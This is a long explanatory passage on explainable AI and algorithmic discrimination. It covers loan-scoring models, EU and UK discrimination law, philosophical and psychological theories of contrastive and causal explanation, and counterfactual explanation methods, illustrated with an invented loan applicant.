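# Human explanation, explainable AI and algorithmic discrimination

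## What are explainable AI and algorithmic discrimination?

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that make the decisions of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful discrimination caused by a computer system's output. For example, a scoring program may give women fewer points than men, or apply a rule that disadvantages one ethnic group more than others without sufficient justification.

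Explainable AI and algorithmic discrimination both concern organisations that use software to make decisions about people. Banks use it to grant loans, employers to sort job applications, and tax authorities to select returns for checking. The person an organisation makes a decision about is called the *decision subject*. Someone refused a loan will often want to know why, and may suspect that their sex, age or origin played a part. Whether an explanation can answer that question and address that suspicion depends a good deal on how the system works and on what the law counts as discrimination.

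### How a model scores people

In machine learning, an algorithm derives a scoring rule from past cases, instead of a programmer writing it by hand. A lender, for example, starts with a table of old loans, with one row for each borrower. Most columns hold facts that the lender knew when it made the loan, such as income and address, and one column records whether the borrower repaid. The learning algorithm looks for the combination of facts that best predicts repayment. The developers keep some rows aside, check the predictions against them and make adjustments. The resulting model takes in the facts about a new applicant and returns a score, which the lender compares with a cut-off.

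Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, a law article on the right to an explanation, note that developers judge a model by measuring how well it performs, without examining its internal structure. A lender can therefore use a model that predicts well but that nobody on its staff understands.

Some models are easy to understand all the same. Take an invented lender that approves a loan at a score of 50 or more and calculates the score like this:

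> score = income in thousands of euros + 2 × years in the current job − 10 × missed payments − 6 if the applicant lives in area A

Ana applies for a loan. She earns 40,000 euros a year, has been in her current job for 5 years, has missed no payments and lives in area A. Her score is 40 + 10 − 0 − 6 = 44, so the lender refuses the loan. An applicant with the same income, time in their job and payment record who lived anywhere else would score 50 and get the loan.

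### Why the workings may be unreadable

Anyone who has this formula can work out in their head what it gives for a new applicant. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, treat that ability as the minimum that understanding a model requires. They call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people can no longer do this, and they name four mathematical properties that matter:

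- Linearity. In the lender's formula an extra thousand euros of income adds one point, whether the applicant earns 20,000 or 90,000.
- Monotonicity. More income never lowers the score.
- Continuity. A small change in income produces a small change in the score, never a sudden jump.
- Dimensionality. The formula has only four inputs. People cannot picture relationships in more than three dimensions, and each further input makes the whole harder to keep in mind.

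A complex model may be awkward on all four counts. It might have three hundred inputs. It might add points for a long stay in one job if the applicant rents a flat but subtract them if the applicant owns a house, and then only above a certain age. A person could understand any one of these rules alone, but not thousands of them interacting.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, describes the extreme case. Deep neural networks, the models behind most modern AI, can have more adjustable numbers (parameters) than there were data points in training. These numbers interact in non-linear ways, so nobody can conclusively trace an output back to particular inputs. The paper contrasts this with research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Large language models, the models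 behind chatbots, add another difficulty because they choose each word partly at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs.

Secrecy and the need for expertise, as well as complexity, can keep a decision subject from understanding a decision. A lender may withhold a very simple formula because it regards the formula as a trade secret or fears that applicants would tailor their answers to it. Or it may publish computer code that few applicants can read. Selbst and Barocas point out that both problems are older than machine learning and can affect any kind of decision. Ana may be in this position, because the lender's staff can read the formula but she has only a letter of refusal.

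### Ways of explaining a decision

Explainability has no agreed definition. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use the word for how far someone can explain a model's output to a human ("why did the model recommend this?"), and *interpretability* for how far a human can understand the model's inner workings ("how did it get there?"). They mention that the US standards institute NIST uses the two terms the other way round, so it helps to check which meaning an author intends.

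The most direct solution is a readable model, one simple enough for people to follow from input to output. Examples include the lender's formula and a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of if-then questions.

If the model is not readable, the organisation needs a *post-hoc explanation*, produced after the decision with a separate technique. *Feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the decision. An insurer could use it to tell a driver that the premium depended 40% on driving history, 30% on the type of vehicle and 20% on location. The best-known methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, and LIME, which slightly alters the case many times and fits a simple model to the results.

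A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. Ana's lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of 46,000 euros. It could instead tell her that 8 years in her job would have been enough, or a home outside area A. All three statements are true, but each would give her a quite different impression of why the lender turned her down.

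Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations may also misrepresent what the model did, and that a misleading explanation can look believable. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and *plausibility* is how convincing it is to the person who receives it. A lender's explanation could be plausible but unfaithful, and the applicant would have no easy way of telling.

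### What counts as discrimination

A scoring model distinguishes between people, which is usually lawful. A lender, for example, may prefer applicants who pay their bills. But the law forbids discrimination based on certain characteristics, called *protected attributes*. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Other countries have different lists, and Finland's includes language. Car insurers in the European Union used to consider a driver's sex when setting premiums, but EU law now prohibits this.

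Edwards and Veale explain that deleting the protected attribute from the data may not prevent discrimination, because the remaining columns, such as occupation or postcode, may be related to it. A permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute is a *proxy*. One of their examples is Kozmo, an American company that delivered online orders within the hour. In 2000 it faced a lawsuit for refusing to deliver to black neighbourhoods in Washington, DC. Kozmo replied that it had chosen neighbourhoods by their internet use and not by race, but choosing by internet use can also exclude black neighbourhoods.

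An algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it to. If a company uses its past hiring decisions to train a program that filters job applications, the program will probably reproduce some of the preferences of the people who made those decisions. According to Edwards and Veale, the literature is more concerned with systems that discriminate without anyone's knowledge than with developers who build their prejudices into a system.

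European law divides discrimination into two kinds. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute; the closest American term is "disparate treatment". In a Finnish example from July 2015, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a rural area who wanted to buy building materials online. He had no record of payment defaults. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that his score was based on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. The company did not look into his income. The system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group, so men got fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

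Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal called this multiple discrimination. It prohibited the company from repeating the practice and imposed a conditional fine of 100,000 euros, in a decision that the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) dates to 21 March 2018. In a statement on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman described it as the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending and said the practice was not exceptional. The statistics behind the score may well have been correct, since men in Finland did default more often than women, but the tribunal would not let the company refuse one man credit because of what other men had done.

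*Indirect discrimination* (roughly "disparate impact" in American terms) occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put one group at a particular disadvantage. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) prohibits such rules when they would disadvantage people of one racial or ethnic origin, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive applies to jobs, housing, education, and goods and services available to the public.

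A case about the Greek police shows how the idea works for sex. In 2007, every applicant to the Greek police academy had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. According to the law firm Thompsons, the academy turned away Maria-Eleni Kalliri, who was 1.68 metres tall. The rule did not mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men. In *Judgment in Case C-409/16* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a rule may be unlawful discrimination against women, since the police may not need it to function properly.

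Under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, a rule is indirectly discriminatory if it applies to people with and without the protected attribute, it puts those with the attribute at a particular disadvantage, it puts the complainant at that disadvantage, and whoever applies it cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. This defence is available for indirect discrimination in general, but the Act's definition of direct discrimination allows it only where the attribute is age.

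Ana's case is harder to classify than the Finnish one. The lender's formula contains no protected attribute, so it does not discriminate directly on its face. But if many residents of area A belong to an ethnic minority, the area is a proxy for ethnicity, and the six-point deduction may put that minority at a disadvantage. If the lender answered that borrowers in area A have defaulted more often, a court would have to decide whether that justifies the deduction. The points for years in the current job could also raise a problem if women more often leave jobs to look after children. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) give a similar example, in which a mother has to give up her job because she cannot work the employer's shift pattern. The formula is completely readable, but it cannot settle these questions because it contains no information about who lives in area A or who changes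 jobs.

### Two questions

Researchers were already working on explanation in the 1980s and 1990s, when many AI programs were *expert systems*, which applied explicit rules. Interest then declined but had returned by 2017, along with the question of whether explanations of machine decisions should follow the way people explain things to one another. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) warned that AI researchers were mostly building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users, and urged them to draw on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a long survey whose first version dates from 2017, set out what those fields have found, for example that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else.

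The other question is whether explanation is the right remedy for unfair decisions, including discriminatory ones. The Finnish authorities handled the two separately. The tribunal banned the discriminatory scoring, while the Data Protection Ombudsman, acting on a complaint about the same company, ordered it to tell the complainant the logic behind its automated decisions. Many commentators hoped that a "right to an explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, would help people challenge decisions that harmed them. Edwards and Veale argued in 2017 that such a right was unlikely to be a complete remedy and might encourage a "transparency fallacy". Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that explanations of a model are necessary but not sufficient for judging whether its rules are acceptable, which also requires an account of how its developers came to build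 it that way.

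## What do people want to know when they ask why, and which answers do they accept?

Ana's lender refused her loan because she scored 44 and needed 50. If she asks "Why did you refuse me?", she may be thinking of someone who did get a loan, and the right answer depends on who that is:

- Ben has the same income, years in the job and payment record as Ana, but he lives outside area A. The area made the difference.
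- Carla lives in area A and has the same job and payment history as Ana, but she earns 46,000 euros. Income made the difference.
- David lives in area A and matches Ana's income and payment record, but he has been in his job for 8 years. Time in the job made the difference.

The formula and Ana's score are the same in all three comparisons. In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", P is the *fact* and Q is the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* cites what makes the difference between the fact and the foil, whereas a *causal explanation* cites one or more causes of what happened, with or without a foil. Philosophers have studied contrast by arguing from examples. Psychologists have studied which causes people name and which explanations they like, mostly through experiments with short invented stories.

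### Why this rather than that?

Carl Hempel's theory of explanation was the leading one for much of the twentieth century. It holds that people explain an event by giving good grounds for expecting it, such as a law of nature and some facts from which the event follows. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), collects cases that do not fit. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. A man who takes vitamin C for a cold will almost certainly be well within a week, but the vitamin C does not explain his recovery, because he would almost certainly have recovered by then anyway.

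An explanation can also give no grounds for expecting what it explains. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, and few of them do. A doctor will still explain a patient's paresis by his untreated syphilis, although it would have been wrong to predict that he would develop paresis.

Van Fraassen's solution begins with the question. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "Why was it Adam who ate it?", "Why did he eat the apple and not some other fruit?" or "Why did he eat it instead of giving it back to Eve?" That he was hungry is a good answer to the last of these but a poor answer to the one about other fruit. Van Fraassen therefore describes a why-question by three things:

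- The *topic* is the fact in question, for example that Adam ate the apple.
- The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, for example that Adam ate the apple, that he ate a pear, and so on.
- The *relevance relation* settles what kind of thing counts as an answer. "Why does blood circulate?" may call for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues).

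Someone who answers "because A" claims that the topic is true, the other members of the contrast class are false, A is true, and A is relevant in the required way.

Whether we can explain why a man has paresis depends on whom we compare him with. If a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has the disease, the answer is that only he had untreated syphilis. Now suppose someone asks about the same man just after learning that every member of his country club has untreated syphilis. The contrast class is now the other members, and there is no known medical answer.

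Van Fraassen concludes that science determines which factors are relevant, and context determines which of these explain the event. He borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner imagines a different road with the same brakes, while the carriage-builder imagines different brakes on the same road. Nobody can do both at once, so the answers do not simply add up to one bigger answer.

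Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's formal definition places no limit on the relevance relation. Someone who believed in astrology could choose a relation that made the position of the planets an explanation of a death. Van Fraassen does say that the factors must be scientifically relevant, but that requirement, which largely determines what counts as an explanation, is not part of his three-part definition.

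### Comparing causal histories

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its *causal history*, the whole structure of causes behind it. Suppose a drunk driver with a bald tyre crashes on an icy road, at a blind corner, as another car is coming. Each of these causes has causes of its own, reaching back to the birth of the driver's grandmother and beyond. Nobody could give the whole history, so every answer is partial. People who name the tyre, the drink or the driver's upbringing as "the cause" need not disagree about what happened. They may be interested in different things, such as what was to blame or what someone could put right.

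A questioner can use a foil to indicate which part of the history to describe. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, and he asks why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He went because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. His rule is to cite a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the foil had it happened.

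Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference* (1993), shows that this rule allows bad answers. Suppose Smith and Jones both had syphilis, but only Smith developed paresis. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis, whereas if Jones had developed paresis, his own syphilis would have caused it. By Lewis's rule, "because Smith had syphilis" therefore explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. But it doesn't explain the difference, because Jones had syphilis too.

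Lipton's own rule, which he called the *Difference Condition* in a 1990 paper, compares two actual histories. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and point to the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. For Smith and Jones it works like this:

1. Find a cause of the fact. Smith's untreated syphilis caused his paresis.
2. Look for the corresponding event on the other side, which would be untreated syphilis in Jones.
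3. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast. If Jones had it as well, it does not, and the search has to go on.

With a different foil, the same steps lead to a different answer. Lipton takes an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré about a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing food. If the foil is India in other years, when it had neither drought nor food reserves, the drought makes the difference. If the foil is another country that had the same drought but had reserves, the missing reserves make the difference. Similarly, if Johnson took steroids and won a race, the steroids explain why he beat a runner who took none, but not why he beat one who took them too.

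Lipton also explains why people use foils. "What would have been different if there had been no famine?" is a very vague question, since a famine could have been avoided in many ways. Comparing the country with another one holds constant everything the two share, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about. In the same way, Ana can ask about Ben without having seen the lender's formula. Foils also help with repairs. A complete list of the causes of a car's black smoke is of little use to its owner, because many of those causes also keep the engine running. It is more useful to learn why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

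Lipton admits that the Difference Condition is incomplete. It gives no exact test of when two events correspond, and it works less well without a second actual case, as when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. It also gives no rule for handling several differences, some of which have opposite effects. Suppose Ana compares herself with Eva, who lives in area A, has been in her job for 5 years, earns 60,000 euros and has missed one payment. Eva scores 54 and gets the loan. Her income raised her score and the missed payment lowered it, but the condition does not settle whether an explanation should mention both.

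### Are contrastive questions really different?

Some philosophers think foils add nothing to ordinary causal explanation. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", and David-Hillel Ruben and John Carroll have also argued that contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones. If they are right, someone who has explained why P happened and why Q didn't has nothing left to explain.

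One simple way to explain why P happened rather than Q is to explain P and then point out that P ruled out Q. Lipton replies that many facts and foils do not exclude each other. Smith's paresis, for example, did not prevent Jones from having it too. Even where only one outcome is possible, as in a race with a single winner, this approach gives the wrong results. Suppose Johnson runs especially well at high altitude and the race took place in the mountains. That may explain why he won rather than Christie, but it does not explain why he won rather than Williams if Williams is also good at altitude, even though Johnson's victory ruled out a win by either of them.

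Reading the question as "P and not Q" avoids the first of these problems. The usual objection is that explaining a conjunction requires too much. A full account of why the lender refused Ana and accepted Ben would cover both scores, including income and years in the job, but someone who wants to know why it treated them differently needs only the area. Temple's side could answer that nearly all explanations are partial, as Lewis says, and that "rather than" only indicates which part to give. On that view, the foil is part of the conversation and helps determine which answer to give, but it is not part of what is explained.

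Lipton allows for plain why-questions, but the notes *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* argue that a question with no stated foil means "Why P rather than not-P?", so all why-questions are contrastive. Kareem Khalifa, a self-described "card-carrying" contrastivist, points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* finds two kinds of contrast in the case of Smith and Jones, because Smith differs from Jones and could also have escaped the disease himself. Lipton similarly thought that people who ask about Jones often want to know what would have been different about Smith.

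The disagreement is about the logic of the question, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle it. Both sides accept that the comparison a person has in mind affects which cause is worth mentioning.

### Choosing one cause among many

Experiments bear out that last point. Denis Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, reviews work by Ann McGill on a well-known finding, that people explain their own choices by the thing chosen and other people's choices by the chooser's character. Asked why they chose chemistry, students tend to talk about chemistry; asked why a roommate chose it, they tend to talk about the roommate. McGill asked some people "Why did *you in particular* choose chemistry?", and the gap shrank a great deal. It seems to have come largely from an unstated foil. (Bertram Malle later combined 173 studies of this supposed gap and found that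 it was close to zero on average.)

People usually don't state a foil, so listeners have to supply one. According to Hart and Honoré, listeners compare what happened with what normally happens. For example, a train crashes at a bent rail. It would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, but trains of that weight often run at that speed without crashing. The bent rail is unusual, so people call it the cause and treat the speed and weight as background.

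Hilton and Ben Slugoski tested this idea in 1986. Their participants read that Ralph trips over Linda when they dance, that almost everyone else does too, that he trips just as often over other partners, and that he has almost always tripped over Linda in the past. Comparing these cases should reveal no cause, because the tripping happens whoever is dancing. But participants said there was something special about Ralph and about Linda. Other participants read the same pattern about Sally, who buys something at a supermarket. Almost everyone buys something there, and Sally has done so before and does so in other supermarkets. These participants said there was nothing special about anyone or anything. Both groups already knew that most shoppers buy something and that most dancers do not keep tripping.

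Answers in these studies also depend on the choices researchers offer. Hilton compares experiments in which participants could attribute an event to a person, a thing, the circumstances or a combination of these. When the form listed every combination, 61% and 48% of answers in two studies were combinations. When participants had to write combinations in themselves, the figures were 35% and 37%. People's apparent preference for single causes may therefore be partly due to how the questionnaires were designed.

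"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and both seem to matter. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008), in *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment*, told students about a university department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups regularly take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students agreed that Professor Smith caused the problem (2.2 on average) and disagreed that the assistant did (−1.2). Frequency cannot explain the difference, because both took one pen and both groups did so regularly.

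One explanation is that people want to blame Smith and adjust their view of the causes to fit. In *Cause and Norm*, Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) looked for cases without blame. In one, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch its battery at the same time, and only one of the wires is supposed to touch it. Participants said the other wire was the cause. In a second, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist also signs the form, and the patient recovers. Participants were more willing to credit the recovery to the doctor than to the pharmacist. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that when a norm is broken, people imagine what would have happened if everyone had kept to it, and that this draws their attention to the factor that broke it. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann have defended a less ambitious reading, in which participants take "Who caused the problem?"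 to mean "Who is accountable for it?" That reading fits the pens well, but it is harder to apply to the wires, because a wire can't be accountable.

Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*, turned the idea into a calculation. They suppose that people imagine alternative versions of an event and imagine normal versions more often. When the imagined version leaves out a factor, people check whether the outcome would disappear. When it includes the factor, they check whether the factor would be enough to bring the outcome about:

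> causal strength = (how often people imagine the factor absent × whether the outcome then disappears) + (how often they imagine it present × how often the outcome then follows)

Suppose people imagine the professor taking a pen in 10% of versions of the event and the assistant in 90% (invented figures). The desk runs out of pens only if both take one. The professor's strength is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the assistant's is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

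If a single missing pen were enough to cause the problem, removing either person would no longer prevent it, so the first half of the sum would be zero for both. The professor's strength would fall to 0.1 and the assistant's would rise to 0.9. The model therefore predicts, surprisingly, that people will find an abnormal factor *less* of a cause when either factor would have been enough. Icard and colleagues tested this with new stories and found the predicted reversal, which is better evidence for the model than its fit with results already known. Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas (2023) proposed a rival calculation in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*. They assume that people imagine versions of events that are both likely and close to what happened, then pick the factor that correlates most strongly with the outcome across those versions. Their calculation matched people's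 judgments better than the competing models did, both in their new experiments and in data from earlier ones.

### A taste for simple explanations

People also choose between explanations when they do not know what happened, and they favour simple ones. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, Tania Lombrozo (2007) asked participants to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms. Two other diseases caused one symptom each, so an alien with both of those diseases would also have both symptoms. When participants were not told how common the diseases were, they strongly preferred the single disease.

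Preferring the single disease may be reasonable, since two illnesses at once are often less likely than one. Lombrozo therefore made the two-disease explanation more probable in some versions. Suppose, for example, that the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000 and each of the others affects 1 in 20, independently. About 1 alien in 400 then has both of the others, which makes the two-disease diagnosis about two and a half times as likely. Many participants still chose the single disease when it was less likely, and it took disproportionately strong evidence to change their minds. Those who chose this improbable diagnosis also later overestimated how common the disease was. Participants stopped favouring the simple diagnosis when the probabilities clearly supported two diseases.

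Michael Pacer and Lombrozo reported in 2017 that people judge how simple an explanation is by counting only the causes it leaves unexplained, rather than all the causes in it. An explanation in which one disease causes another can therefore seem as simple as one with a single disease.

Hilton discusses a case in which people prefer the longer explanation. Asked why John stopped at a restaurant, participants in a study by Leddo, Abelson and Gross rated "he was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a more likely explanation than "he had money in his pocket", even though a combination can never be more probable than one of its parts. Hilton suggests that they were judging how good an answer each sentence would make, and that money alone is a poor answer because people expect restaurant customers to have some. In a later experiment, participants found the money more informative and relevant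 once they knew that John was hungry.

### Explaining as a kind of conversation

Hilton sees an explanation as a reply to someone, which should follow the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation. Speakers should say what is probably true, give enough information, keep to the point and be clear. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, broke apart in 1986 after a launch in cold weather. "Because it was cold" is a true explanation, but it means little to someone who doesn't know that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that cold makes rubber stiff. An engineer who knew all this would learn nothing from it. The cold is the right answer for someone who asks why this launch failed when others had succeeded, but someone asking about the design needs to hear about the seals.

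Hilton therefore separates finding the cause from fitting the explanation to the listener. He tested the distinction with two stories from the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth. In one, a factory worker has lung cancer, and the factory has nine times the cancer rate of comparable factories. Participants then learned that the man smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family. They became less convinced that the factory was to blame, and rated that explanation as less true and less relevant. In the other story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that this was a routine test at a watch factory, they were just as sure that the hammer had broken the watch, but they no longer considered "because the hammer hit it" a good explanation. Most watches survive the test, so a fault in the glass would be a better explanation.

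The watch example is useful evidence because only the relevance of the answer changed. Someone may reject an explanation because they think it is false, in which case they need better evidence. But if they believe it and still haven't learned what they wanted to know, they need to hear about a different part of what happened.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this belongs to explanation as such. Lewis thought that an explanation should be true, new to the listener, on the right subject and not too much to take in, but that the same standards apply to information about any complicated structure, such as Melbourne's trams and railways. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) takes a related view. It starts from the minimal assumption that "why" and "because" communicate that one thing depends on another, usually as an effect depends on its cause, and derives several familiar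 features of explanations from how speakers and listeners reason about each other. If that is right, the definition of an explanation need not include those features. Miller and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) draw on this tradition when they call for explanations of machine decisions that are contrastive, selective and social.

The relevant answer also depends on whether somebody acted on purpose. In *How People Explain Behavior* (1999), the psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes reasons from causes. If Anna trips, people cite a cause, such as a wet floor. If she leaves a party early, they cite her reasons, the beliefs and wishes that led her to decide, such as wanting to catch the last train. They may also mention what lay behind those reasons (she has always worried about getting home) or, if the action was difficult, what made it possible. Malle's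 evidence comes from sorting the explanations people give and from asking people to judge behaviour. In an earlier study with Knobe, participants largely agreed about which of 20 behaviours, including sweating, were intentional, whether or not the researchers had given them a definition of "intentional".

A score from a formula does not fit neatly into either of Malle's groups. Ana's 44 points have causes, which are the numbers that went into the formula, but the deduction for area A also has reasons, because somebody at the lender decided to include it. A person who asks "Why did you take six points off for where I live?" probably wants those reasons, which a more detailed account of the arithmetic will not provide.

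### Satisfying but empty

Lewis insisted that an explanation is no better for telling people what they hope to hear. A man who sees the CIA behind every event should be told whether it was involved. Lewis's claim is about what makes an explanation good. Experiments have tested whether people can tell a good explanation from one that merely sounds good, and the results are not very encouraging.

People overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked Yale graduate students to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and stayed lower after they tried to answer a question that required understanding, such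 as how to pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* and found it in further groups of participants. It was much weaker or absent for knowledge of capital cities, film plots and procedures such as baking biscuits, so it is more than general overconfidence. They suggest that people mistake being able to see a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. Most people also seldom have to explain how a zip works, so they never discover the gap in their understanding.

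A reason can also persuade without containing any information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly "Thoughtful" Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had experimenters ask 120 people at a university photocopier to let them go first. Some experimenters gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and some said "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue. When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed with the real one.

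Each condition of the small request had only 15 or 16 people. Valerie Folkes repeated part of the study in 1985 and found that people did pay attention to the reason, even for small favours. For example, they were less obliging when the person simply did not want to wait. The photocopier study also measured whether people gave way, which they might do out of politeness without thinking the explanation was good.

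In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were real and others were circular, just restating the finding. Half also mentioned brain areas, which had no bearing on the logic. People without training in neuroscience could tell the real explanations from the circular ones, but rated the circular ones considerably higher when they mentioned the brain. Students taking a neuroscience course made the same mistake. Neuroscience experts did not, and they rated real explanations lower when these included irrelevant brain facts.

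## How can a machine's decision be explained by contrast or by cause?

People sometimes accept explanations that are empty or false, so a program that generates explanations needs a definition of a correct one. Computer scientists have based such definitions on contrast and on cause, the two ideas that philosophers discuss. The definitions are exact, but whoever applies them still has to choose what to compare the decision with and which causes to include.

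### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give a counterfactual explanation with every automated decision. In their version, every input that the explanation does not mention keeps its value, and the others ideally change as little as possible. A program finds such an explanation by solving this problem:

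> arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the application as it stands, in this case Ana's four inputs.
- x′ is an altered version of the application. "Arg min over x′" means "the x′ that makes the rest as small as possible".
- f is the model, so f(x) is Ana's score of 44. Training adjusts a model to fit the data, whereas this search leaves the model alone and adjusts the data.
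- y′ is the score she needs, 50. The squared term is zero when x′ scores exactly 50 and grows as x′ misses it.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two applications.
- λ (lambda) sets how heavily a miss counts compared with distance. In practice the program keeps raising λ until x′ scores close enough to 50.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

> d(x, x′) = the sum, over all inputs k, of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

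MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical applicant is from the median on that input. Dividing by it puts euros and years on one scale and makes a change count for less on inputs where applicants differ a lot. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to concentrate the change in one or two inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

The program has to choose between the three changes that would each get Ana the loan. Suppose the MAD is 10,000 euros for income and 2 years for time in the job (invented figures). The extra 6,000 euros of income are then a distance of 6,000/10,000 = 0.6 and the extra 3 years in the job are a distance of 3/2 = 1.5, so of these two the program picks income. At another lender, applicants might have similar incomes but very different job histories, with MADs of 3,000 euros and 5 years. The distances would then be 2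 and 0.6, and the program would pick years in the job, although Ana and the formula are the same. If only a quarter of applicants live in area A, the MAD for that variable is zero and the program can't divide by it, so somebody has to decide how big a change moving house is.

Wachter and colleagues saw how much the choice of distance matters when they tested a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score (LSAT). For each of five students, they looked for changes to these inputs that would have produced an average prediction. With squared, unscaled differences, the program assigned students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, still using these differences, it changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. With the distance above,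 it left the grade averages alone and changed the exam scores. It also changed the two black students' race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that a scale based on other applicants' data is arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. She cares about how much money, time or effort a change would take, which differs from person to person and which the lender mostly doesn't know. Searching for the easiest change may also hide the fact that the decision depended mainly on something the applicant cannot change.

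Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which a program can find by starting the search from different random points. Ana could then choose among them. But Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method can always find an explanation while also mentioning only values that differ from the applicant's own and guaranteeing that everyone with those values gets a different decision. An income of 46,000 euros would get Ana the loan, but someone with that income, her job history and address, and one missed payment would score 40 and be refused. To guarantee the loan, the explanation would also have to mention things about Ana that need not change, such as her clean payment record. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation and find that nearly all existing methods produce the same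 type, a change that works for this applicant if nothing else about her changes.

### Causes and foils in a formal model

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables linked by equations. *Exogenous* variables get their values from outside the model, and *endogenous* variables get theirs from the equations. In a model of Ana's refusal, her circumstances are exogenous, one equation turns them into a score, and another turns the score into a decision. An *intervention* overrides the value of a variable and leaves the other equations as they are. Overriding the value for Ana's area and recalculating shows what would have happened if she had lived elsewhere.

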